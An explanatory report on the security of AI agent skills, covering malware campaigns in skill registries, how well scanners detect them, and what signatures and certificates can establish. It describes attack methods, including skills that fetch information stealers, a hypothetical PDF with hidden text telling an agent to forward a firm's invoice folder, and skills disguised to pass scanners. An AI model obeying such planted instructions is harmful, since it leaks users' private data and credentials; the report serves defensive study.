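# Trust Tiers and Certification for the Skills of Autonomous AI Agents

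## What is an agent skill, and why must it be trusted?

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads when it meets a relevant task. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025 and published it as an open standard that December. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now looks after it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen products have adopted the format, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex, and that public marketplaces list hundreds of thousands of skills.

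Many of those skills come from strangers, and an agent that loads one may have access to its user's files, passwords and email account. Two proposals address this danger. Trust tiers let a skill do more as evidence about it grows, from appearing by name in a list up to acting without a person's approval. Certification would supply that evidence by having a named party state, in a form others can check, that a particular version of a skill has a particular property. Nearly all the research on either proposal dates from 2026, and much of it is in preprints that nobody has replicated.

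### Agents, runtimes and tool calls

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools that act on the world, for example by opening a file or sending a message. The software around the model, called the runtime or harness, carries out these calls.

A tool call is a short structured message in which the model names an operation, such as opening a file or running a command, and its arguments. The runtime reads the message and either carries out the operation or refuses it, then adds the result to the text that the model reads next, and the cycle repeats. The model never touches a file directly, so the runtime is the natural place for a check. In Anthropic's agent software, for instance, the operator can write allow and deny rules. According to Anthropic, these rules determine whether a call goes through, but not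 whether the tool is available to the model. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, bases a trust scheme on this arrangement. He assumes only that every tool call passes through a step where the runtime can intervene, and nothing about the model itself.

### What a skill looks like on disk

One example will serve throughout. Suppose a small firm receives its suppliers' bills as PDFs and wants an agent to add them up each month. Somebody has published an invoice skill for this. It reads the PDFs in one folder, runs a script that totals them, writes the result to a spreadsheet and emails the spreadsheet to the firm's accountant. On disk it might look like this:

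```
invoice-totals/
├── SKILL.md
├── scripts/total.py
└── assets/summary-template.xlsx
```

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a short header, which must contain a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. The instructions follow in ordinary prose, with no restrictions on format. A skill may also include folders for scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates. The developer Simon Willison (2025) called the specification "deliciously tiny" but also heavily under-specified, and the under-specification matters a good deal for security.

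An agent loads a skill in stages because a model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). At startup, the runtime gives the model the name and description of every installed skill, which take up about 100 tokens per skill (tokens are the word fragments in which models process text). If a request seems to fit a description, the model calls a tool to read the body of that skill's SKILL.md file, which should stay under 5,000 tokens. It opens the skill's other files only when the task calls for them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) gives the example of a skill for handling PDF documents, where the model reads SKILL.md, then a second file on filling in forms, and then carries out the user's request.

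That PDF skill also contains a Python script that extracts form fields, and the model can run the script without loading its code into the context window. This saves tokens, but it makes the model's judgement a poor safeguard against a bad script, since the model may never have seen the code it runs.

### A definition, and the neighbours of a skill

The most detailed attempt to say what all skills have in common, whatever their file format, comes from Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey whose title abbreviates "systematization of knowledge". They define a skill as four things together, S = (C, π, T, R):

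- C is the applicability condition. It takes what the agent currently observes (O) and its goal (G) and returns yes or no, or in symbols C: O × G → {0,1}. For the invoice skill the answer is yes when the user wants the month's bills totalled.
- π is the policy, which picks the next step from the current observations and the history so far (H). The step is either a single action from the set A or another skill from the library Σ, so π: O × H → A ∪ Σ. Skills can therefore call skills.
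- T is the termination condition, T: O × H × G → {0,1}, which settles whether the skill has finished, successfully or not.
- R is the interface: a name, the parameters the skill accepts and what it returns.

Jiang and colleagues justify each item on the list by showing what happens without it. Without C, a skill cannot select itself, and without T, a caller cannot tell when to resume. Without R, no other program can invoke the skill, and without π, the skill is only a label.

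This definition fits a real SKILL.md only loosely. C amounts to the model's reading of the description field, T is at best a sentence in the instructions, and the header has no field for parameters or return values. None of the four parts specifies what the skill may access. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proposes a six-part definition that includes the skill's tools, along with a rule that a skill may activate only if the current context permits every tool it declares. The six-part definition is more useful for questions of trust, though the rule protects nobody if the declaration is incomplete.

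A skill differs from a tool, a plan and a prompt. A tool is a single operation with a fixed interface, such as "send an email". A skill combines tools with the logic for when to use them and when to stop. Jiang and colleagues compare the difference to that between a system call and a library routine. An agent makes a plan for one task and then discards it, whereas a skill persists between sessions and can therefore be reviewed. A skill is harder to distinguish from a prompt, meaning text that someone gives the model to steer it, because a skill without scripts is also just text. Badhe and colleagues separate the two by when they are loaded. They count a standing instruction at the start of every session as a prompt, and a written procedure that the agent fetches only for a particular kind of task as a skill.

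The same paper compares how far someone can verify each of these before use. A tool has a schema to check against, but the paper rates a skill as only partly verifiable. Most of the difficulty with certificates comes from this limit.

### Why installing a skill grants authority

People accept strangers' skills because skills help agents complete tasks. Jiang and colleagues report that agents passed 24.3% of tasks on the SkillsBench benchmark without skills and 40.6% with curated ones, while skills the models wrote themselves slightly lowered the pass rate. These results come from a single benchmark and have not been peer reviewed.

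Installing a skill usually means copying its folder to a place where the agent looks for skills. This creates no account or password. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it doesn't add a tool either, because according to Anthropic, skills run through an existing tool built for that purpose. According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026), installation gives a skill the standing to direct the agent persistently, without confirmation of each action, but adds no privilege that the session lacked. The skill can reach whatever falls within the agent's ambient authority, the access a program has because of the session it runs in. If a firm's bookkeeper starts the agent from her own login, the agent can by default open whatever she can open, and the skill's instructions can influence what it opens.

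What a skill can access depends on the runtime. Li and colleagues point out that the same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what code can reach) on Anthropic's API, but with the user's full local privileges under Claude Code. Claude Code has since added its own isolation modes. Users tend to be asked for consent only once. In December 2025, security researchers demonstrated live ransomware in the form of a skill. After one approval, it could read and write files, download code and open network connections with no further prompts.

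The optional `allowed-tools` field in a skill's header lists tools that the skill may use without asking. Pandey and colleagues note that in at least one major agent, the field removes the confirmation prompts for those tools but leaves every other tool callable. Listing only one tool in the field therefore does not confine the skill to that tool.

ChatGPT plugins, an earlier kind of extension that OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024, ran on the plugin maker's own servers, could perform only the operations listed in a machine-readable manifest, and went through a mandatory review. But writing one required knowing how to program, they could not express long procedures, and few developers or users adopted them. Skills let anyone write a procedure in plain prose, without a binding manifest. Li and colleagues point out that a runtime may sandbox a skill, but because its author doesn't have to state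 what it needs, neither the user nor an auditing program can tell whether the sandbox's permissions match those needs.

### The four capabilities of the invoice skill

Stating what a skill needs takes a vocabulary. A capability is a named kind of action on a named target, such as reading one folder or sending mail to one address. Metere, who develops the open-source runtime from which he draws his scheme, proposes a minimal set of nine kinds. The invoice skill needs four capabilities:

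| Capability | Target | Metere's term | Can the runtime undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files | The folder of invoices | `fs.read` | Nothing to undo |
| Run a program | The totalling script | `spawn.proc` | Depends on what the script does |
| Write a file | The spreadsheet | `fs.write.rev` | Yes, if the write goes through the runtime's own buffer |
| Send an email | The accountant's address | `publish` | No |

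Metere has no separate term for email. The closest is `publish`, which covers posts to an external channel. He does call email an irreversible action, meaning that the runtime cannot undo its effects by itself.

Permission to run a program allows much more than its one line in the list suggests. Once the script starts, it works through the operating system instead of the runtime's tool calls, so it can open other folders or connect to the internet unless a sandbox prevents it. Pandey and colleagues therefore hold that even an accurate declaration cannot establish the limits of what a script does.

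The other difficulty is that this honest, ordinary office skill combines private data, untrusted content, and an outbound channel, which Pandey and colleagues call the "lethal trifecta." The folder holds private business records, its contents come from outside the firm, and the agent can send things out by email.

### Harm from the skill and harm through its data

The invoice skill could do damage because something is wrong with the skill itself. Its author might have added a line to the script that copies the folder to his own server, or a sentence to SKILL.md that tells the agent to do so. Attackers published at least 1,184 such skills in one marketplace campaign that came to light in February 2026. A careless script could also do damage, for example by adding up the wrong column. Metere also considers skills that agents write and register themselves, through a model's error or after hostile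 input, and treats them as no safer than an attacker's. In all these cases the fault is in the package, so a reviewer has at least a chance of finding it before anyone installs the skill.

Now suppose that the skill is sound, but one supplier sends a PDF with an extra line in tiny type saying that any AI system processing the document should forward the whole folder to a certain address. The agent extracts the text, and the model receives that line in the same stream as the bookkeeper's request and the skill's instructions. If the model complies, the supplier has carried out a prompt injection, which is placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. The agent has become a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. In this case, the supplier has used the agent's access to the firm's mail account.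 The computer scientist Norm Hardy used the term in a 1988 article for the same kind of problem in conventional software.

Jiang and colleagues observe that this kind of attack "bypasses skill-level trust verification entirely". A reviewer who read every line of the invoice skill would find nothing wrong, because the malicious instructions are in the supplier's hidden text. A defence has to work when the skill acts. A runtime that lets the skill send mail only to the accountant would block an attempt to forward the folder to a stranger, but would let through a message to the accountant in which the hidden text had changed a total or a bank account number.

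Writers in this field also use "prompt injection" for hostile instructions inside SKILL.md itself, and the mechanism is the same. Li and colleagues cite work which found the skill-file version harder to defend against, because the whole file consists of instructions and a filter has no plain data to separate them from. For certification, the location of the hostile text matters more than the name of the technique, because an examiner can inspect the skill but can't inspect next month's invoices in advance.

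### What is permitted and what is known

Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit any others, starting with the contents of every bundled file. This assumes that users can read code and have time to do so. A certificate would let one competent examiner do the audit for many users, provided that their runtimes can use the result. That requires keeping two quantities separate.

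A skill's trust tier is what the runtime lets it do. In the scheme of Jiang and colleagues, the agent sees only the name and description of a skill in the lowest tier, while a skill in the highest tier acts without approval for each action. A skill's verification level is how much evidence exists about it, which in Metere's scheme ranges from none to a machine-checked proof. The two scales are separate, although Metere's runtime derives much of the permission mechanically from the evidence. The invoice skill might have passed every test anyone has devised, and the firm might still want the bookkeeper to approve each email because a sent email can't be recalled. A user in a hurry can also give full autonomy to a skill that no one has ever read, and with most of today's runtimes nothing in the skill format will stop her.

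## How common are dangerous skills, and what do checks at installation catch?

The danger of running an unread skill with full autonomy depends on how many available skills are malicious and how many of those a check at installation would stop. Most attempts to measure these numbers came after February 2026, when security firms exposed a campaign that had filled one popular agent's registry with malware.

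### The ClawHavoc campaign

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs on its user's computer, where it can run commands, change files and connect to the network. Its users find extra skills on ClawHub, a public registry. In early 2026 attackers registered there as developers and uploaded skills in bulk, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security firm Antiy. The website uinat, a weaker source, dates a first batch of 28 skills to January 27–29 and a second of 386 to January 31 to February 2.

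The malicious skills posed as ordinary tools for tasks such as tracking finances or analysing social media. VirusTotal (2026), a service that checks submitted files for malware, traced 314 of them to a single account. Typically, the instruction file included what looked like a routine setup step, which downloaded and ran an information stealer, a program that searches a computer for secrets and sends them to its operator. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* lists browser passwords, the system's password store, the SSH keys developers use to log in to servers, and cryptocurrency wallets among the targets. Jiang and colleagues add API keys, the secret strings that programs use to identify themselves to online services. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, the packages often looked clean because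 the skill only told the agent to download malware stored elsewhere.

ClawHub responded by adding two checks, VirusTotal's and its own ClawScan, and blocking downloads of skills rated malicious. According to the security vendor Penligent, ClawHub starts the VirusTotal check by computing a fingerprint of the skill package and looking it up among files VirusTotal already has on record. A language model then reads the package, ClawHub acts on the verdict, and a new scan runs every day. OpenClaw warns that a clean result cannot rule out every abuse written in plain language.

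Despite the checks, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that nobody had blocked when it searched ClawHub between February and May 2026. OpenClaw banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

### Why the counts of malicious skills differ

Koi Security, the firm that named the campaign, first counted 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then listed on ClawHub, or 12%. It later raised the number to 824. OpenClaw Launchpad's *ClawHub Malicious Skills Report*, a secondary source, attributes the increase to further audits of the registry, which had meanwhile grown from about 3,000 skills to more than 10,700. Antiy counted 1,184, the "nearly 1,200" of Jiang and colleagues, using packages in the registry's historical repository, which keeps deleted skills. According to OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites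 to hide in plain sight*, when the OpenClaw team removed a skill from the registry's database, its files stayed in the public GitHub repository, and people who cloned the repository still received them.

These three numbers are compatible because they count different things. One is the number of bad skills an early audit found in the registry, another is the number a later audit found after the registry had grown, and another is the number attackers had ever uploaded. A fourth figure is harder to reconcile with them. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco for more than 800 malicious skills making up roughly 20% of the registry, which would imply a registry of about 4,000 skills. With 10,700 skills in the registry, the share is under 8%. The 20% figure probably comes from dividing a later count by an earlier total.

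All of them count packages, and attackers republish the same package many times. The benchmark *MalSkillBench* (2026) includes 703 malicious skills from real registries. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) removed copies with identical contents, which left 193.

The number of listed packages is also a poor guide to the number of victims. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that one family of malicious skills reached 1.7 million downloads, and that attackers had cloned skills and added the harmful code later, after a check at installation would have passed them.

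### Flawed skills and malicious skills

Much of the confusion about how common dangerous skills are comes from counting careless skills together with malicious ones. Jiang and colleagues cite 36.8%, from the security company Snyk, in one place as the share of skills with a security flaw and in another as the share that are malicious. Only the first description fits Snyk's data. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues analysed 3,984 skills for Snyk in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*. They found at least one critical issue in 13.4% and confirmed 76 malicious payloads, equivalent to 1.9% of the skills. Snyk explains in its own post that its findings include both insecure skills and malicious ones.

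Even the figure of 76 is imprecise. Snyk's *Technical Report* (2026) counts republished copies separately, which raises the figure, and reports that the team had no time to review every skill its scanner flagged, which lowers it.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of flaws in skills. The researchers collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025, before ClawHavoc, and kept 31,132 after removing duplicates, very short skills, those not in English and those whose source was no longer available. Their scanner looked for 14 risky patterns and found at least one in 26.1% of the remaining skills. The patterns range in severity from hidden instructions to installing a software library without specifying its exact version, which is poor practice but very common among honest programmers. Skills that bundled scripts had about twice the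 odds of a risky pattern (odds ratio 2.12) as skills made only of instructions.

To test the scanner, two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand without seeing its results. They judged 63 of them vulnerable. The scanner had caught 52 of these, a recall of 82.5%, and had wrongly flagged 8 others, for a precision of 86.7%. The missed skills and false alarms nearly cancel out. If these rates hold for the full collection, the corrected share of vulnerable skills is 26.1% × 0.867 / 0.825, or about 27%, within the 23–30% range that Liu and colleagues give.

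They also report that 5.2% of skills show high-severity patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim about intent, because their high-severity list includes reading passwords and access keys, which many legitimate skills must do to log in to a service.

Counting malicious skills requires proof of what a skill does. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started from 98,380 skills, narrowed them to 4,287 suspicious candidates and confirmed 157 as malicious by their behaviour, about one in 627. Yang and colleagues later reviewed the 157 by hand, asking whether each skill could do harm and whether its author meant it to. They agreed that 95 were malicious, judged 34 benign, and found the other 28 either risky but well meant or impossible to classify. So even trained reviewers examining the same package may disagree about whether it is malicious,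 at least in the harder cases.

Newer counts, with other methods and on other collections, come out in the same region:

- *MalSkills* (2026) presents a detector and a scan of about 150,000 skills from seven registries. It flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400.
- Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, in *ClawHub Security Signals*, compiled the verdicts on 67,453 ClawHub skills. The registry rated 206 malicious and 25,504 merely suspicious. Several of the researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation, and the dataset is not meant as an estimate of prevalence.
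- The antivirus firm ESET analysed roughly 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns*. It called about 25,000 suspicious and more than 3,000 malicious.

| Source | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 | At least one risky pattern | 26.1% |
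| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | At least one critical issue | 13.4% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious, copies included | 1.9% |
| ESET | about 900,000 | Rated malicious | 0.3% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | Rated malicious by the registry | 0.3% |
| *MalSkills* | about 150,000 | Confirmed malicious | 0.3% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | Confirmed malicious by behaviour | 0.16% |

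Outside the weeks of a campaign, probably between one skill in 600 and one in 300 is malicious. I read this as a minimum, because reviewers confirm only what a scanner has first flagged and registries delete some of the worst skills before anyone counts them. Two other collections don't help estimate the rate. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on 35,878 skills, but these are submissions, not a sample of any marketplace. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports a count by the security firm Acronis, but not the total number of skills needed to calculate a rate.

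### What each kind of check examines

The checks examine different parts of a skill. A skill can be written as S = (C, π, T, R), where C is the condition for using it, π is the policy for choosing each next step, T is the condition for finishing, and R is its interface to other programs.

The simplest check compares files with known malware. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing a single character produces a different string. If the hash matches one on a list of bad files, the registry can block the skill with almost no risk of error, but a new or slightly altered file won't match. In June, VirusTotal (2026) described a plug-in that runs this kind of check inside an agent and hard-blocks only files whose exact hashes VirusTotal has already flagged. Antivirus signatures are somewhat looser, since they match a stretch of bytes typical of a malware family. A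 hash comparison covers every byte of the folder but doesn't interpret the contents, so it gives no information about C or π except whether the files have been seen before.

A digital signature identifies who released a file, which has little to do with whether the file is harmful. Acronis documented a campaign, not involving skills, in which criminals obtained valid signing certificates through a series of shell companies and replaced each certificate when the issuer revoked it.

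Code rules look for suspicious constructions, such as a line that downloads a program and runs it at once, or one that asks for administrator rights. Better scanners also trace data through a script to see, for example, whether the contents of a password file end up in a network request. In the invoice skill, such rules would cover `total.py`, the part of π written as code, but they can only search for set phrases in the prose of SKILL.md.

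That leaves a large gap, because an instruction in English can do as much damage as a script. Liu and colleagues give the example of a skill that tells the agent to summarise the user's SSH keys in its reply, which involves no suspicious code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on components that the security firm OX Security flagged between July and October 2026. Of the flagged skills, 44% contained instructions to send data out, and none ran code during installation, the stage that scanners for conventional software packages focus on.

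A language model can read a skill's prose and compare the description in the header, which serves as C, with what the instructions and scripts do. It can therefore notice that a skill advertised for adding up invoices also opens the browser's password store. Scanners use language models in different ways. Cisco's skill-scanner puts the whole skill into one prompt and adds the model's findings to those of its rules. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses three specialised prompts, then a further pass that discards findings the model can't confirm. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard has an agent explore the files in three stages. The community tool skill-vetter is itself a skill that guides a coding agent through a review.

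None of these checks covers much of T or R. A SKILL.md file barely specifies either, so a scanner has nothing to compare the result with. If the invoice script adds up the wrong column by mistake, it will pass every scanner described so far.

The remaining option is to run the skill in a sandbox. SkillDetonate, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, has an agent use the skill there and records, at the operating-system level, which files it opens, which programs it starts and where it sends data. It also marks sensitive data when the agent reads it and follows the marks through files, processes and the agent's own text, so it can recognise theft even when the skill's wording is innocent.

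The limitation follows from the definition of π as a function from observations and histories to actions. A sandbox run evaluates that function along one path, with the inputs the tester supplied. If the agent doesn't carry out the harmful instruction during the test, the recording shows nothing suspicious, which Help Net Security gives as the main reason SkillDetonate misses real malicious skills. The function can also return another skill from the library Σ, and a scan of one package does not cover the packages it calls.

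### How often the checks are wrong

Yang and colleagues ran the best independent comparison so far. They tested six detectors built by others, four in use on public registries and two from the community, on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven datasets. They repeated each test that involved a language model with three different models, so some results below are ranges.

| Detector | Method | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills blocked |
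|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own engine | Rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| skill-scanner | Rules only | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| SkillSpector | Rules only | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| skillscan-security | Rules | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| skill-scanner | Rules and model | 88.1–95.1% | 16.6–17.8% |
| SkillSpector | Rules and model | 68.7–94.2% | 7.0–22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Agent | 79.8–87.5% | 7.3–13.6% |
| skill-vetter | Agent | 92.4–94.6% | 6.3–30.8% |

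With rules alone, three of the four detectors missed between 48% and 93% of the malicious skills, and the fourth blocked half of the benign ones. *MalSkillBench*, which uses a larger set of 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills, shows the same trade-off for commercial services. VirusTotal raised 4 false alarms but caught only 21.6% of the malicious skills, while Snyk's scanner raised 82 and caught 28.7%. *MalSkillBench* attributes the misses to harmful steps that often look like plausible prerequisites and leave no fixed marker to match.

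Adding a language model helps a great deal, but the result depends on the model. skill-vetter blocked 6.3% of benign skills with the open-weight model Qwen3.6 and 30.8% with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4's detection rate was less than two percentage points higher. GPT-5.4 cost about 50 cents per skill in that set-up, compared with about a tenth of a cent for Qwen3.6.

The benchmarks probably overstate how well all of these tools work. Scores were lower and more varied on skills from real registries than on synthetic datasets, each of which repeats a few attack designs. On one set of real skills, AI-Infra-Guard's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is best) was 0.16 with one model and 0.79 with another. That set is especially hard because all of its benign skills were packages that earlier researchers had labelled malicious.

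Yang and colleagues also reviewed the errors by hand. Access to credentials or local files was the most common source of false alarms, at 36% of the findings they examined. One detector blocked a phone-call skill for sending its API key to the service that had issued it, which is a normal way to log in. A detector could make the same mistake with the invoice skill, which reads private business records and emails the result. Distinguishing this from data theft requires knowing whose address the spreadsheet goes to and whether the user wanted it sent there.

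The agent-based detectors often identified malicious behaviour but then dismissed it as harmless or out of scope. This accounted for 324 of AI-Infra-Guard's 412 misses across the three models. The problem seems partly fixable. When Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's prompt to address these failures, its average F1 score improved in eight of nine test settings, by up to 22.7 percentage points.

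These findings concern malicious skills as their authors wrote them, or as researchers built them for a benchmark. *Cloak and Detonate* (2026) found that deliberately disguised skills pass most scanners.

In its developers' own tests, SkillDetonate detected about 97% of attacks on a synthetic benchmark, with about 2% false alarms, and about 87% of the real malicious skills that could still run. On the synthetic benchmark, Cisco's scanner detected 45% and a plain agent 56%. One passage of the paper gives 95% instead of 97% for SkillDetonate, so the exact figure is uncertain. A more serious limitation is that the developers chose and ran the comparison themselves, and nobody has yet repeated it. A run takes about two and a half minutes per skill, which is acceptable for a registry that tests each version once.

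### What an alarm is worth

A detector with 97% detection and 2% false alarms sounds nearly perfect. Its usefulness depends on how rare malicious skills are.

Suppose a registry holds the 98,380 skills of *Do Not Mention This to the User*, of which 157 are malicious, and runs such a detector over all of them. It catches 97% of the 157, about 152. It also flags 2% of the other 98,223, about 1,964. The registry now has 2,117 alarms, of which 152 are right. That is 7%. In general, if p is the share of malicious skills, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

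P(malicious | alarm) = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p)).

A person has to separate the 152 from the 1,964. Liu and colleagues needed 15 to 30 minutes to label a skill by hand, so one reviewer would need between 530 and 1,060 hours to check all 2,116 alarms.

By the same arithmetic, the detector misses about 5 malicious skills and passes some 96,000 benign ones, so a skill that passes has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being malicious, compared with 1 in 627 beforehand. But this assumes that new malicious skills resemble those in the test. An attacker can run the public scanners on his own package before he uploads it, and I see no reason why he wouldn't.

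How often an alarm is right depends on how common malicious skills are, as well as on the detector. In early February 2026, when 12% of the skills on ClawHub were malicious by Koi's count, an alarm from this detector would have been right about 87% of the time. A registry could reasonably block a skill on an alarm during an attack campaign, then send the same alarm to a reviewer a few months later if malicious skills have become rarer.

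For half of all alarms to be correct at ordinary prevalence, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.16%. *MalSkills* achieved a similar rate, with 220 false alarms in about 150,000 skills (0.15%), and 65% of its alarms were correct. Nobody reviewed the skills it didn't flag, so the number of malicious skills it missed is unknown.

Most detectors in use are far from this. Yang and colleagues found that SkillSpector recommended against installing 45.8% of 84,560 ClawHub skills. If fewer than one in a hundred is malicious, nearly all of these warnings concern skills that are at worst careless. Users who see "do not install" on almost half of all skills will likely start to ignore it. On the benchmark, SkillSpector had blocked between 7% and 22% of benign skills, so the benchmark understates how often users see warnings. Test sets of benign skills are often too clean. A proof-based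 analyser in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) raised no alarm on 270 benign skills, but all 270 had been generated to be harmless.

One remedy is to act only when several checks agree. If two detectors of this quality made mistakes independently, requiring both to raise an alarm would leave about 148 true alarms and 39 false ones, so about four in five flagged skills would be malicious. The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because different scanners raise false alarms over the same ordinary features, such as reading a password to log in. Koc and colleagues also found little agreement when they compared VirusTotal, a set of static rules and SkillSpector on the same ClawHub skills. All three flagged only 0.69% of them.

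Several scanners can also pass the same malicious skill. In late November 2026 the firm AIR Security described a campaign called TrojanPony, in which attackers copied popular skills for Claude Code, left the original functions working and added a password stealer for Windows. The campaign had reached 487 public code repositories, according to IT之家's *速查：专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷*. On November 26 one of the malicious skills was still on the marketplace skills.sh, where it had passed three separate security audits. Nobody had submitted its malicious files to VirusTotal, so a hash lookup would have found no match.

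## What would a certificate for a skill say?

The TrojanPony skill on skills.sh carried three passed audits, and a user could fairly have read them as a promise that the skill was safe. All they showed was that three scanners had found nothing they recognised. The word "certified" is open to the same misreading, because an issuer could mean at least five different things by it. For the invoice skill, from the weakest to the strongest:

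1. A particular signer published exactly these files.
2. A scan of the files found nothing known to be bad.
3. The skill stays within its declared capabilities.
4. The skill does its task reliably, so it adds up the right column every month.
5. The skill is safe for this firm to use, with its mailbox, its suppliers and its accountant.

A stronger claim about a skill doesn't always include the weaker ones. For example, a skill could total invoices perfectly for years while sending copies of them to an unauthorized party. An issuer therefore has to state which claims it is making.

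### What a signature establishes

A digital signature depends on two keys, long numbers that the signer generates together. She keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. To sign the invoice skill, she runs a formula on its files and her private key. The result is a short string called the signature. Anyone with the files, the signature and the public key can run a second formula to check that the three match. If somebody changes one character of `total.py`, the check fails, and nobody can feasibly make a new signature that passes without the private key.

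In Metere's scheme, the signature covers the manifest and the contents together, so an attacker can't attach an accurate manifest to a different script. The operator also keeps a list of accepted public keys, called the trust root, because a valid signature from an unknown key proves only that somebody holds that key. The runtime rejects an old signed version once it has encountered a newer one, which stops an attacker from bringing back a version with a known vulnerability.

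Checking a signature doesn't involve reading or running the script. If the author added a line to `total.py` that copies the invoices to his own server, the check would still succeed, because he signed the script with that line in it. A signature is more useful after the damage is done, when the operator can refuse everything else signed with the same key.

Ordinary software has a more developed version of this claim. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that grades the evidence about how somebody produced a package. SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels:

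| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Build L1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes, but the record is easy to forge |
| Build L2 | A hosted build platform that generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | A hardened platform that isolates builds from each other and from the signing keys | Tampering during the build |

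An earlier version of SLSA had a single scale from 1 to 4. Version 1.0 dropped the parts about source code, and the current version, 1.2, restored them as a separate Source track, which SLSA describes as covering how each revision of the source came about. This track suits skills better because users usually install the SKILL.md file as the author wrote it, with no build step.

Even the highest level covers only where software came from. SLSA doesn't assess code quality or identify organisations that deliberately produce malicious software. A hosted platform would build an attacker's source code as faithfully as anyone else's. A level also applies to only one build, not its dependencies. According to SLSA's *Frequently asked questions*, requiring the same level for every dependency would force everyone to start at the far end of the supply chain. If `total.py` relies on a library to read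 PDFs, the skill could reach Build L3 while the library has no record.

Each SLSA level above L1 corresponds to a specific attack, and skill certificates could copy this feature. SLSA also provides a common format for verified properties that don't fit either track, which a certifier could use to publish a claim about a skill's behaviour.

### What a clean scan establishes

A scan does examine a skill's contents, but the value of a clean result depends on how many problem skills the scanner misses. *After the Party* (2026) compared scanners against a reference standard on OpenClaw's registry. After weighting, they caught between 21.67% and 61.06% of problem skills, so even the best missed nearly four in ten. The study concludes that neither a single scanner nor a majority vote can substitute for ground truth.

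*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) points out that the verdicts in the dataset OpenClaw itself publishes are automated, and that nobody has published any scanner's detection rate on the collection. There is therefore no known upper limit on the number of dangerous skills with a clean verdict. An issuer who wants to certify a scan can honestly state that a named version of a named scanner found nothing on a named date.

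### Do skills stay within what they declare?

Capability containment is the first claim that concerns behaviour. The claim is that the set A of capabilities a skill actually uses is a subset of the set D that it declares. It fails only if the skill uses capabilities it does not declare (A \ D). Capabilities that the skill declares but never uses (D \ A) do not violate it.

If the invoice skill's author forgot to declare the email, A \ D contains the permission to send mail, and the bookkeeper is running a skill that can do something she never agreed to. If he instead declared access to the whole disk "to be safe", containment holds, but an attacker who hijacks the agent through a supplier's PDF can reach the whole disk. A certificate of containment is therefore more useful when the declaration is narrow.

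Wu, Li and Liu of Palo Alto Networks ran the largest comparison of the two sets in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026), using 49,943 skills collected from the OpenClaw registry in early 2026. To find D, a parser read the header and any manifest files, and a language model read the descriptions. To find A, code analysers traced what the scripts do, and the model read the instructions. Both sets used the same vocabulary of 29 capabilities, such as reading a credential or sending data over the web. The model had to quote a passage from the skill for each capability it reported, and a filter removed the 5.7% of its claims that had no matching passage.

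They found 250,706 mismatches, and 80.0% of skills had at least one. The share rises to 91.0% when counting every skill separately, instead of by name, and including mismatches that their grouping method left unsorted. A little over half, 135,187, were capabilities that a skill used but did not declare.

*Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,556 skills that contain code and found that only 9.4% went beyond their description, so it would be wrong to conclude that four in five skills deceive their users. In a further 24.3%, the code was more specific than the description but stayed within its scope, for example by saving a report to a particular path when the description mentions only a report.

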